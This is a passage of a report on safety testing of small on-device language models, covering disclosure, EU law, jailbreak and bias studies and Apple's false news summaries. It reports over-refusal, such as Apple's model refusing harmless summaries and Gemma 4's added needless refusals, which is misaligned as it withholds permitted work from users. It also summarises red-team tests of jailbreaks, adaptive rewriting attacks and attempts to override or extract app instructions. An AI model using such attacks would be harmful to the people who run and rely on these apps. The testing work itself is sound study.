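The documents for Gemma are a poor substitute for documents on Gemini Nano, even though Google announced in 2025 that Gemma 3n shared its architecture with the next generation of Gemini Nano. An architecture is the arrangement of a model's layers and the operations they perform. Whether the model refuses a request depends on its parameter values, which come from training. The pre-trained and post-trained versions of Gemma 4 E2B, for example, share an architecture but not their safety training.

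A Gemma model card could cover a version of Gemini Nano only if Google confirmed that the two models had the same parameters, or at least the same safety training. Even then, the card would not cover the adapters and filters that Android adds.

### Reasons for withholding figures

Developers have a good reason to keep test prompts private. Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, updates its prompts to try to avoid this. It tested 14 models on both the new prompts and the original 2024 set, using the same AI judge to score answers from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). The models scored 0.06 lower on average on the new prompts, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the new prompts may be harder.

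The risk of contamination is a reason to withhold prompts but not results. Apple's 2024 violation rates came from a private set of prompts, and publishing the rates did not contaminate the set. A developer could also publish the number of prompts in each category and a few examples that it no longer uses for testing.

The risk of helping attackers find a model's flaws is a weak reason to withhold figures for open-weight models, because an attacker can test a private copy. Outside researchers did much the same with Gemma 4 in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. Their attacks almost never worked in four categories of harm but succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time for misinformation. Readers could not infer such a difference from Google's claim of improvement in every category. The figure is probably more useful to the maker of a news app, who can add a filter or choose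 another model, than to an attacker, who could have found the weakness anyway.

The argument is somewhat stronger for closed models such as Apple's and Gemini Nano, since outsiders cannot examine their parameters. But people can still test these models on their own phones, and because the models run locally, the developer may never notice. Developers do have good reason to keep working attack prompts private until they have fixed the problem. Microsoft made a reasonable compromise with Phi-3.5 by naming the type of attack, the harms it produced and the languages it worked in, without publishing the prompts.

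The most serious objection is that people can easily draw misleading comparisons from safety figures. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect score of 1.00, but only because moderation software on their developers' servers blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A phone model tested without filters would look worse even if its trained refusals were just as good. How testers count failures can matter as much. In the Gemma study, counting every reply that was not a refusal as harmful would have overstated the attacks' success by a factor of two to three on the models the attacks were developed against, and six to sixteen on other models.

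Developers can largely deal with this objection by publishing the test conditions: whether filters were on, who or what judged the replies, and what counted as a failure. The objection is also much weaker when a developer compares a model with its own predecessor, because it can test both in the same way. Google already makes such a comparison when it claims that Gemma 4 significantly outperforms Gemma 3 and 3n on safety. It presumably has figures to support this, and publishing them would be less misleading than publishing the claim alone.

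There may be a simpler commercial reason. A company that publishes a failure rate of 8 per cent while its competitors publish nothing risks headlines about that figure. This would help explain why three companies came to publish fewer figures, though none of them has given it as a reason. If so, a law requiring every developer to publish failure rates would remove the disadvantage of going first.

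### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models on the market by then, such as Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested a rule of thumb for deciding which models count as general-purpose. A model normally does if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate for language models is

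training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the parameter. Using the numbers of parameters and tokens that Meta and Microsoft have published gives these estimates:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
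| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | Up to 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | Up to 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10²² |

Only Llama 3.2 3B is above the threshold of 10²³ operations. However, the estimates for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B leave out the training of the larger models that Meta pruned and distilled to make them. One of those, Llama 3.1 8B, took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so if regulators count that training, the 1B model is also over the threshold.

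The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Training Llama 3.2 3B took just over a sixtieth of that number of operations. Adding the full training of the two larger models Meta used, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, brings the total to only about 7 × 10²⁴. A model with 4 billion parameters would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ alone, so phone-sized models are unlikely to face these stricter rules.

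Outsiders cannot make the same estimate for the newest models from Apple and Google, because neither Apple's June post nor the Gemma 4 report gives the number of training tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model such as AFM 3 Core would pass 10²³ floating-point operations at about 5.6 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.2.

The developer of a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has four main duties under the EU AI Act. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Only the summary has to be public. The documentation for regulators covers the model's design, training process and data, but the Act requires evaluation results and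 red-teaming details only for models with systemic risk. A developer could therefore comply without publishing any violation or over-refusal rates.

Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence and Phi-3's MIT licence should qualify. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 probably does not, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Under the Commission's guidelines, a free and open-source licence cannot include restrictions based on the number of users. Meta may therefore have to provide more documentation for Llama 3.2 3B than Google does for Gemma 4.

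Apple's models and Gemini Nano have no open licence, so the exemption does not apply to them. If their newest versions count as general-purpose, Apple and Google have to give app makers information about the models' limitations. But the Act does not list refusal rates or safety test results among the information they must include.

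## Independent safety tests of Phi, Gemma and Llama 3.2

Because anyone can download Phi, Gemma and Llama 3.2, outside researchers can measure the failure rates Google and Meta left out and check the ones Microsoft published. Most of their tests use single prompts in English. The researchers often find more harmful answers than Microsoft did, but their results also support several of the developers' claims. The results give little support to the idea that a model is unsafe because it is small.

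### The AILuminate grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems on a test called AILuminate. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, released the grades on 4 December 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The test covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and unqualified advice on health or money (*AILuminate*, 2025). The prompts imitate a malicious or vulnerable user with no more than moderate knowledge, and a set of evaluator models checks whether the replies break the rules.

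MLCommons grades each system against a reference that combines two of the best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

| Grade | Violating replies, compared with the reference | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than half as many | Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3.5-MoE, two Claude 3.5 models |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, GPT-4o and others |
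| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | OLMo 7B |

The grades agree with what Google and Microsoft had reported. Gemma 2 9B had done slightly better than GPT-4o in Google's comparison on safety prompts, and AILuminate also gives it a higher grade than GPT-4o. Microsoft's red team had found that Phi-3.5-MoE typically refused direct requests but, more worryingly, complied over several turns of conversation. AILuminate could not have detected this weakness because it sends only single prompts.

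The bands are wide, so two systems graded Good can differ threefold in how often they fail. MLCommons also tested both Phi models through an API, so a filter on the host's server could have improved their results. Ministral 8B, for example, rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested it with output moderation. MLCommons listed that version separately, which suggests it would have mentioned a filter on the Phi models if it had known of one.

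### Direct requests to small models

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. A classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers ran two larger models, Qwen3-14B and StableLM 2 12B, through the same test. Their rates for plain, undisguised questions convert to these counts:

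| Model | Harmful answers (of 70) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 9 | 12.9% |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | 10 | 14.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 | 14.3% |
| Phi-3-mini (128k version) | 12 | 17.1% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 13 | 18.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14 | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 21.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19 | 27.1% |

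With only 70 questions, a rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the order of the models within the table means little. The difference between these models and the rest of the field is much clearer. Of the 59 small models, 22 gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions, and none of those 22 came from Microsoft, Google or Meta.

Meta did not publish failure rates for Llama 3.2, so the study's figures cannot contradict Meta. In the study, roughly one in four harmful questions got a harmful answer, which is a good reason for app makers to add a guard model.

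Google claimed that Gemma 3's violation rate was low. The 1B version's rate of 22.9 per cent in this study does not sound low, but the study applies a stricter standard than Google's. Its questions cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, none of which is among the five kinds of content that Google's policy for Gemma 4 forbids, so an answer can fail the test without breaking Google's rules.

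All nine Phi, Gemma and Llama models in the table gave harmful answers more often, on average, under deliberate attack. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B rarely refused outright in Indian languages.

### Phi-4-mini under three testers

Two outside groups have tested Phi-4-mini, for which Microsoft also published a failure rate. Microsoft reported that 3.75 per cent of the model's responses in English were harmful, and an average of 3.9 per cent in seven other languages. Wang and colleagues found a rate nearly four times as high.

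Chance does not explain the gap. If Phi-4-mini failed on 3.75 per cent of questions like these, it would fail on average on two or three out of 70, and the probability of ten or more failures would be well under one in a thousand. The questions must have been harder, or the judging stricter, than in Microsoft's test.

The choice of questions is the more likely reason. Advice, lobbying and government decisions account for 25 of the 70 questions. Microsoft's list of what its red team tested on Phi-3 does not mention legal, financial or medical advice, and Microsoft repeated that model's safety process almost unchanged for Phi-4-mini. If, hypothetically, seven of the ten harmful answers were to those 25 questions, the other 45 would have produced three, or 6.7 per cent, which is too close to Microsoft's figure to distinguish from it with so few questions. Across all the models and attacks, Wang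 and colleagues found that lobbying and government decisions were among the categories with the most harmful answers, but health and legal advice were among those with the fewest.

*SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test. The team's software gathered about two million harmful texts from older benchmarks, websites and language models, then removed near-duplicates and any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a random set of models. This left 23,446 prompts in eight languages. A separate model, GuardReasoner, judged 94.77 per cent of Phi-4-mini's replies to be safe.

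This result supports Microsoft's reported failure rate. Zhu and colleagues found a rate only about 1.5 points higher, even though they had removed the easy prompts, which should raise it. The result is also consistent with Microsoft's claim that translated safety data made the model safer outside English, although an average over eight languages could hide poor performance in one of them. Microsoft's own figures showed that the model was weakest in Chinese.

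Gemma 3 12B and 27B had safety rates of 82.83 and 81.25 per cent on the same prompts, so the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model produced less than a third as many harmful replies as either. Part of that lead may come from overlap between Phi's training data and the test prompts. Microsoft used BeaverTails, one of the benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' collection, in Phi-3's safety training. If Phi-4-mini was trained on the same data, that data included some of the test prompts or similar ones.

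The two outside studies are consistent with Microsoft's figure of 3.75 per cent for Phi-4-mini, but they show that it depends on a fairly narrow definition of harm. Developers of apps that answer questions about money or law should expect a higher failure rate.

There is little independent evidence on the safety of Microsoft's newer reasoning models. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a variant of Phi-4-reasoning with extra reinforcement learning, on 120 harmful prompts. The model failed on 7.5 per cent of them, compared with 10.8 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 4.2 to 5.0 per cent for GPT-5-mini, depending on the setting. Microsoft had acknowledged a "minor regression" in safety from Phi-4 to Phi-4-reasoning, but checking this independently would require a score for Phi-4 on the same prompts. There appears to be no outside safety test of Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B,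 the newest Phi model.

### Whether Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3

Google claims, without figures, that Gemma 4 is much safer than Gemma 3 and still seldom refuses harmless requests.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* tested one model from each generation on 400 plain HarmBench prompts before developing any attacks. Gemma 3 12B gave harmful answers to 11.3 per cent and Gemma 4 31B to 4.6 per cent. The difference is larger than chance would explain, and it is consistent with Google's claim that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3. But Gemma 2 9B had a rate of 5.2 per cent, so Gemma 4's improvement on these prompts mostly reversed a decline in Gemma 3. The study ran this test once, with a small Llama model as judge. When a larger Llama model rechecked a sample of the judge's verdicts from the attacks, the two agreed only weakly on what was harmful.

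*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tests whether good scores on public benchmarks carry over to new prompts. A language model wrote harmful requests based on a database of real incidents involving AI. The final set has 1,768 requests, about half of them reworded variants. Two people checked a sample of 200. The main judge was gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an open safety classifier from OpenAI. The researchers also generated harmless questions that sound risky. For comparison, they used scores on older public tests from aiXamine, a platform used to test more than 120 models (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026, *aiXamine*).

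| Model | Safe replies, older tests | Safe replies, new prompts | Harmless requests answered, older tests | Harmless requests answered, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.3% | 93.8% | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.5% | 91.4% | 90.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.4% | 84.4% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 85.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.2% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 98.5% |
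| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 99.0% | 86.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

Gemma 4 is about five points safer than Gemma 3 on the older tests, but both Gemma 4 models do worse than every size of Gemma 3 on the new prompts. The result on the new prompts would contradict Google, and it is what one would expect if Gemma 4 had learned to handle well-known test prompts without becoming safer in general.

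But the paper's safety rates are seriously inconsistent. In the main results, the main judge rated 80.0 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's replies safe and 85.5 per cent of Gemma 3 27B's. In an appendix that compares two judges, the same judge's rates are 65.3 and 13.5 per cent. Someone may have swapped safe and unsafe for Gemma 3, but that would not explain the change for Gemma 4, or for Phi-4, which drops from 86.7 to 72.3 per cent. The second judge, Meta's Llama Guard 4, rated 96.9 per cent of Gemma 4's replies safe and 75.5 per cent of Gemma 3's, so Gemma 4 is far safer on both judges' appendix figures. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, their new prompts are not good evidence against Google's claim, and the plain HarmBench test is modest evidence for it.

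The older tests are not ideal evidence for Google either. Their safety score averages nine tests, two of which check a reply for toxic wording rather than whether the model complied with the request, so a polite but dangerous answer can pass both.

The last two columns are relevant to the second part of Google's claim. Gemma 4 31B refused 14.7 per cent of the harmless requests in the older tests and 2.0 per cent of the new ones, compared with 5.4 and 0.3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. These requests all sound dangerous, so Google could fairly describe 2 per cent as low. But Google does not mention that needless refusals seem to have increased. If they have, some of Gemma 4's improvement in safety may come from greater caution.

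None of these tests included E2B or E4B, the Gemma 4 models that run on phones, so Google's statement that violations were minimal at every size remains unchecked for the sizes most relevant to this report.

### Needless refusals and other languages

Meta published no over-refusal rate for Llama 3.2, but *aiXamine* (2025) tested the 3B model on four sets of harmless requests. The model averaged 93.77 out of 100, among the best scores in the comparison and close to ChatGPT-4o's 94.39. Gemma 2 2B scored 81.0 on the same platform's later scoreboard. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 3B answered 19 of the 70 harmful questions and Gemma 2 2B answered 8. Together, these results suggest that Llama 3.2 3B errs toward answering and Gemma 2 2B toward refusing.

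Researchers disagree about whether developers have to make this trade-off. In *aiXamine*, Deniz and colleagues describe a "safety tax", by which stronger safety training systematically increases over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff (2026)* compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Both findings can hold if making a model more cautious increases its refusals of harmless requests and reduces its compliance with harmful ones, but some developers start with better data than others. Microsoft's XSTest results for Llama 3 and Phi-3-medium are consistent with this explanation.

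Over-refusal rates also vary greatly between tests. When Microsoft ran XSTest, Llama 3 8B refused 2.4 per cent of safe prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports a rate of 11.12 per cent for the same model on OR-Bench, another public prompt set.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B on harmless OR-Bench requests in English and five languages that Google's safety tests left out. Both models refused about 0.3 per cent of the requests in English. In Spanish, the 12B model refused 3.1 per cent and the 27B model 2.5 per cent. The highest rate for either model was 4.75 per cent, for the 12B model in Spanish on the paper's own harder selection. The paper's reported margins are often nearly as large as the rates, so the ranking of languages is uncertain. The results suggest that over-refusal is a minor problem for Gemma 3 in these languages,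 but they do not show whether the models refuse harmful requests equally well in all six.

### Whether smaller models are less safe

Wang and colleagues conclude that small models are more vulnerable than large ones to direct harmful requests because their safety training is weaker. The average small model in their study was more vulnerable, but Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B did at least as well as the two larger models used for comparison. Comparing models of different sizes within a family isolates the effect of size better, because they usually share a developer and much of their training.

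| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (new prompts) | 1B: 6.2% harmful | 27B: 14.5% harmful | Smaller |
| SmolLM (direct questions) | 135M: 48.6% | 1.7B: 71.4% | Smaller |
| Llama 3.2 (direct questions) | 1B: 21.4% | 3B: 27.1% | Difference within chance |
| Llama 3.1 (AILuminate) | 8B: Good | 405B: Good | Same grade |
| Qwen3 (direct questions) | 0.6B: 35.7% | 14B: 20.0% | Larger |
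| StableLM 2 (direct questions) | 1.6B: 75.7% | 12B: 18.6% | Larger |
| Phi-3.5 (AILuminate) | mini: Good | MoE: Very Good | Larger |

The Gemma 3 result comes from the paper with inconsistent figures, but both of its figures for the 27B model place it below the 1B. The table as a whole shows no consistent trend. Across all 59 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only +0.11 between size and the average rate of harmful answers. This is not statistically significant and, if anything, suggests that larger models are slightly worse. The average covers both direct questions and deliberate attacks.

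Models of similar size differ far more. MLCommons' list includes four small open models from different developers, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each received a different grade, from Very Good for Gemma 2 9B to Poor for OLMo 7B. By the definitions of those grades, OLMo gave more than six times as many violating replies as Gemma. Among models with around 3 to 4 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues' rates for direct questions range from 11.4 per cent for Qwen1.5 4B to 75.7 per cent for Dolly, an early open model.

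Training can change a model's safety even when its size stays the same. The version of MiniCPM-2B with only supervised fine-tuning gave harmful answers to 13 of the 70 questions, while the version with DPO added gave them to 32. DPO can weaken refusals that the model learned earlier if the preference pairs mostly reward helpful answers. Differences in training probably also explain why small models as a group appear less safe, since many come from projects that could only afford to build a small model and did little safety training.

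A very small model that is too weak to write a harmful answer will pass a safety test even if it has not learned to refuse. This might explain part of Gemma 3 1B's good score. The model is also more cautious than the larger Gemma 3 models. It refused 15.7 per cent of the harmless requests in the older tests, nearly three times the 27B model's share. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil read replies from a separate set of prompts and found that the larger model often opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full.

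*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about crimes under United States law, tested the objection on Gemma-2B. The model's low harm scores came mainly from refusals, which made up between 62.9 and 92.4 per cent of its replies, depending on how the testers put the request. When it complied, its instructions could be as specific as those of larger models. The objection applied better to some weaker models that Wang and colleagues tested. For example, when asked how to injure someone, TinyLlama repeated a generic phrase about sharp objects, and the classifier still counted the answer as harmful.

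## Independent tests of Apple's on-device model and Gemini Nano

Researchers who test Phi, Gemma or Llama can download the model, keep the same version and run it without filters. Apple's on-device model and Gemini Nano come as part of the operating system. An outside tester needs a suitable phone or computer, can reach the model only through the company's interface, and may receive an update that replaces the model partway through the work. When the model refuses a request, the tester may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from training or from a filter.

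Until 2025, only Apple's built-in features could use its on-device model. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025), for example, used the rewriting options that Apple offers to ordinary users. Testing a model this way is slow, and the results also depend on the feature's adapter and instructions. Researchers can get more direct access, but it takes much more effort. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), which studied other models built into Apple's systems, used firmware downloaded from Apple and a virtual device with its security restrictions removed.

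In June 2025 Apple opened its on-device model to app developers through its Foundation Models framework. Testers could then write programs that sent the model thousands of prompts and stored the replies. They still could not inspect its parameters, and Apple withheld the adapters used by its own features, such as the one for summaries. Results from the framework therefore apply more directly to other companies' apps than to Apple's.

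### Attacks on Apple's model

The security company CyCraft tested the model that same month, on a laptop with the first test version of macOS 26. CyCraft's *A First Look* describes three tests with fixed prompts, in which higher scores are safer. One used 2,280 jailbreak prompts, another used 196 attempts to override an app's instructions, and the third used 300 attempts to make the model reveal those instructions.

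| Test | Apple | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 99.5% | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| Overriding the app's instructions | 70.4% | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Revealing the app's instructions | 75.9% | 44.1% | 51.7% |

Apple's guardrails blocked most of the jailbreak prompts before the model wrote anything, and CyCraft gave full marks for every block. The 99.5 per cent score is therefore a good measure of how an app would withstand well-known jailbreak prompts, but it barely tests the model's trained refusals. Llama 3.2 would probably have scored higher too if CyCraft had added a guard model. CyCraft also did not use a large set of harmless prompts to check for needless blocks.

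Apple's model did less well when the attack could adapt. CyCraft took 50 harmful requests and had another language model repeatedly rewrite each one in response to the Apple model's replies. In 13 of the 50 runs (26 per cent), Apple's model gave technical detail that CyCraft's reviewers thought an attacker might use. Many of the rewritten requests resembled academic questions, so some of the answers may have been reasonable.

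CyCraft also tried Apple's advice to put key words of an app's safety instructions in capitals. The model then resisted 149 of the 196 attempts to override the instructions, up from 138. CyCraft calls this a significant gain, but it could be due to chance, because the increase of 5.6 percentage points is smaller than the margin of error of about 9 points.

In a separate security test, RSAC researchers succeeded in 76 of 100 trials, according to SecurityWeek. They reported the problem to Apple in October 2025, and Apple then strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

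### The August 2026 audit

Pandey and colleagues tested how reliably Apple's model handles ordinary requests and whether its errors could be detected. They ran the roughly 3-billion-parameter model on a laptop through Apple's framework and compared it with Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3B, all running on a hosted service. Each model had to rate its confidence in its answers out of 100, and the researchers counted 80 or more as confident.

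| Measure | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-premise questions answered with confidence | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless texts the model refused to summarise | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| Factual questions answered confidently but wrongly | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 70.1 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 57.1 |

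A false-premise question takes something untrue for granted, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" She won two, and a good reply would point this out. Apple's model gave confident, made-up answers to 76 of 110 such questions and either declined to answer or corrected the premise in the other 34. It declined only one of 150 ordinary control questions.

Two features of the test may have exaggerated Apple's disadvantage. For most tasks, the researchers had Apple's model fill in fixed fields, and a model with an answer field to fill may be less likely to challenge the question. The measure also counts made-up answers only if the model gave a confidence of at least 80. Apple's model gave about 99 for nearly every answer, so all of its made-up answers counted, while some of Llama's may not have. Gemma is probably the fairest comparison because it was almost as likely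 as Apple's model to be confidently wrong about facts, yet it made up far fewer answers to false-premise questions.

When asked for summaries, Apple's model refused 57 of 310 harmless items (18.4 per cent), which included e-mails, news stories and technical questions. The other three models refused none. The summaries that Apple's model did write were the most faithful of the four, at 86.2 per cent, but that figure evidently leaves out the refusals, since the two percentages add up to more than 100. If refusals count as failures, Apple's model produced faithful summaries for only about 70 per cent of the items, compared with 81 per cent for Gemma and 74 per cent for Llama.

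GPT-4o-mini judged whether the summaries were faithful. A second AI judge agreed with it 88 per cent of the time, and no human checked the verdicts. Apple's lead of about five points over Gemma is small enough that human judges might reverse it.

The permissive guardrail setting changed the outcome for only one of 304 items, reducing the refusal rate from 18.8 to 18.4 per cent. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the refusals do not come from a badly chosen setting. However, a developer had reported on Apple's forum that the permissive setting does not cover structured output, which was the audit's default. If the summarisation test used structured output, the setting may never have taken effect, and an app that asks for plain text could see fewer refusals. Running the same items as plain text would show whether this explains the result.

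The model's stated confidence was of no use for detecting errors. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Apple's model had an AUROC of 0.47, the same as Gemma, and Llama and Ministral had 0.52 and 0.50, so all four models failed this test. The calibration error in the table compares confidence with accuracy:

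calibration error = sum over confidence bands of (share of answers in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Nearly all of the Apple model's answers fell in one band, with an average confidence of 98.8 per cent, so an error of 70.1 points means it answered only about 29 per cent of the questions correctly. The strict grading may have counted some correct answers as wrong for all four models, because an answer had to match the expected text exactly after minor tidying.

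Pandey and colleagues then tested whether wrong answers look different from right ones. They took 3,019 short answers that Apple's model had given with high confidence, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 features a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging words. A classifier using these features to identify the right answers reached an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. These features therefore give a user who does not already know the answer almost no way to tell whether the model is right. The researchers did not study how people react to such errors, so the result does not show how much harm the errors cause.

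The paper claims that Apple's errors are harder to detect than those of any other model tested, but its figure for Gemma is slightly lower (0.542 against 0.548). It also includes 108 made-up answers to false-premise questions in this analysis, although 69.1 per cent of 110 is 76. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding much, but reviewers of the preprint should ask about both.

The researchers also tested a remedy that an app maker can add without access to the model's parameters. The app asks the same question five times and withholds the answer if the replies disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this reduced confident made-up answers from 57 to 2. On 103 factual questions, the model alone gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With the check, it answered only 29 questions, 24 of them correctly. The check removed 54 wrong answers but also 20 right ones, and it needs up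 to five times the computation. That could be worthwhile for an app that answers questions about medicines, but probably not for a quiz game.

The audit's figures do not contradict Apple's own, which come from configurations with Apple's adapters. The audit did not control for the hosted service, which remains a difference between Apple's model and the others. When the researchers reran the other three with more random word choice, those models' error rates changed by at most 3.5 points and the ranking stayed the same. The researchers did not record their operating system version, so anyone who repeats the audit after an update cannot tell whether a different result comes from the new model or from the test.

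### False news summaries

The best-known failures of Apple's model came from a feature that summarises notifications. In December 2024, the BBC reported that an iPhone alert attributed to BBC News had falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The alert's other two items were accurate, which probably made the false one more believable. In November, a summary of New York Times alerts had apparently read "Netanyahu arrested", when the story was about an arrest warrant. MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) describes two more cases from a single day in January. One alert named the winner of the world darts championship before the final, and another falsely claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

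Before release, Apple tested whether its summaries amplified sensitive content, with good results, but this test did not measure whether the summaries were accurate. A headline gives the model very little context, and dropping a single word, such as "warrant", can make the summary false.

The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. On 16 January, the date of Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025), it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with the test version of iOS 18.3. Summaries for other apps continued but appeared in italics.

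9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that news summaries returned with iOS 26. Users now have to choose whether to turn them on. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes the red warning shown when users turn on the summaries, which says that summarisation "may change the meaning of the original headlines". heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* showed that the test version still produced some strange results.

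These reports show that errors happened but not how often. Apple lets users report bad summaries, but when the Mangione alert appeared, it had not disclosed how many reports it had received. Even a low error rate would matter at Apple's scale. RSAC estimated that consumers had at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple Intelligence by December 2025. If each device showed one news summary a day and one in 10,000 was false, users would receive 20,000 false summaries a day.

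### Bias in summaries

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of bias in summaries by Apple's on-device model. The non-profit wrote 200 fictional news stories and made four versions of each, changing only the main character's stated ethnicity. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* adds that the researchers had the model summarise each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53 per cent of the time if the character was white, 64 per cent if Black, 86 per cent if Hispanic and 89 per cent if Asian. Each mention was accurate, so a test for factual errors would have missed this bias, which is visible only across many summaries.

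AI Forensics also wrote more than 70,000 texts in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs, such as a nurse and a surgeon. A faithful summary would leave this open. The model picked one of the two people in 77 per cent of cases, and 67 per cent of those choices followed a gender stereotype, compared with about 50 per cent if it had chosen at random. About half of all the summaries therefore contained a stereotyped assumption, and another quarter contained an assumption that went against the stereotype.

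A third test used 900 ambiguous texts about characteristics such as religion, disability and sexual orientation. One text left unclear which of two clients had a positive medical test, and the model's summary attributed it to the gay client. Apple's model made up a connection of this kind in 15 per cent of cases. Google's Gemma 3 1B, with a third of the parameters, did so in 6 per cent, so a model does not need to be large to avoid most of these errors. AI Forensics also found that 72 per cent of the connections Apple's model made up were stereotyped, against 59 per cent for Gemma. That difference could be due to chance, because Gemma's figure is based on only about 54 cases (6 per cent of 900).

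Apple's own notification summaries may differ from those in the test. As AppleInsider explains, AI Forensics built its own app with Apple's developer framework, so it tested the general model without the adapter that Apple uses for its summaries. The results are closer to what people would see in a third-party messaging app. AI Forensics also acknowledges that it designed the texts to expose bias and that real messages may contain fewer ambiguous pronouns, so the 77 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary summaries go wrong.

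According to The Decoder, AI Forensics suggests that the reach of Apple's on-device model could make it a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. If regulators agreed, the Act's stricter rules would apply to the model despite its small size.

### Apple's 2026 models

There appears to be no independent safety test of AFM 3 Core or AFM 3 Core Advanced, the on-device models Apple announced in June 2026. CyCraft and AI Forensics published their results before that announcement. Pandey and colleagues published afterwards, but they describe a general model with about 3 billion parameters, which fits both the 2025 model and AFM 3 Core. Their results may therefore be for the 2025 model, which Apple has since replaced on many devices.

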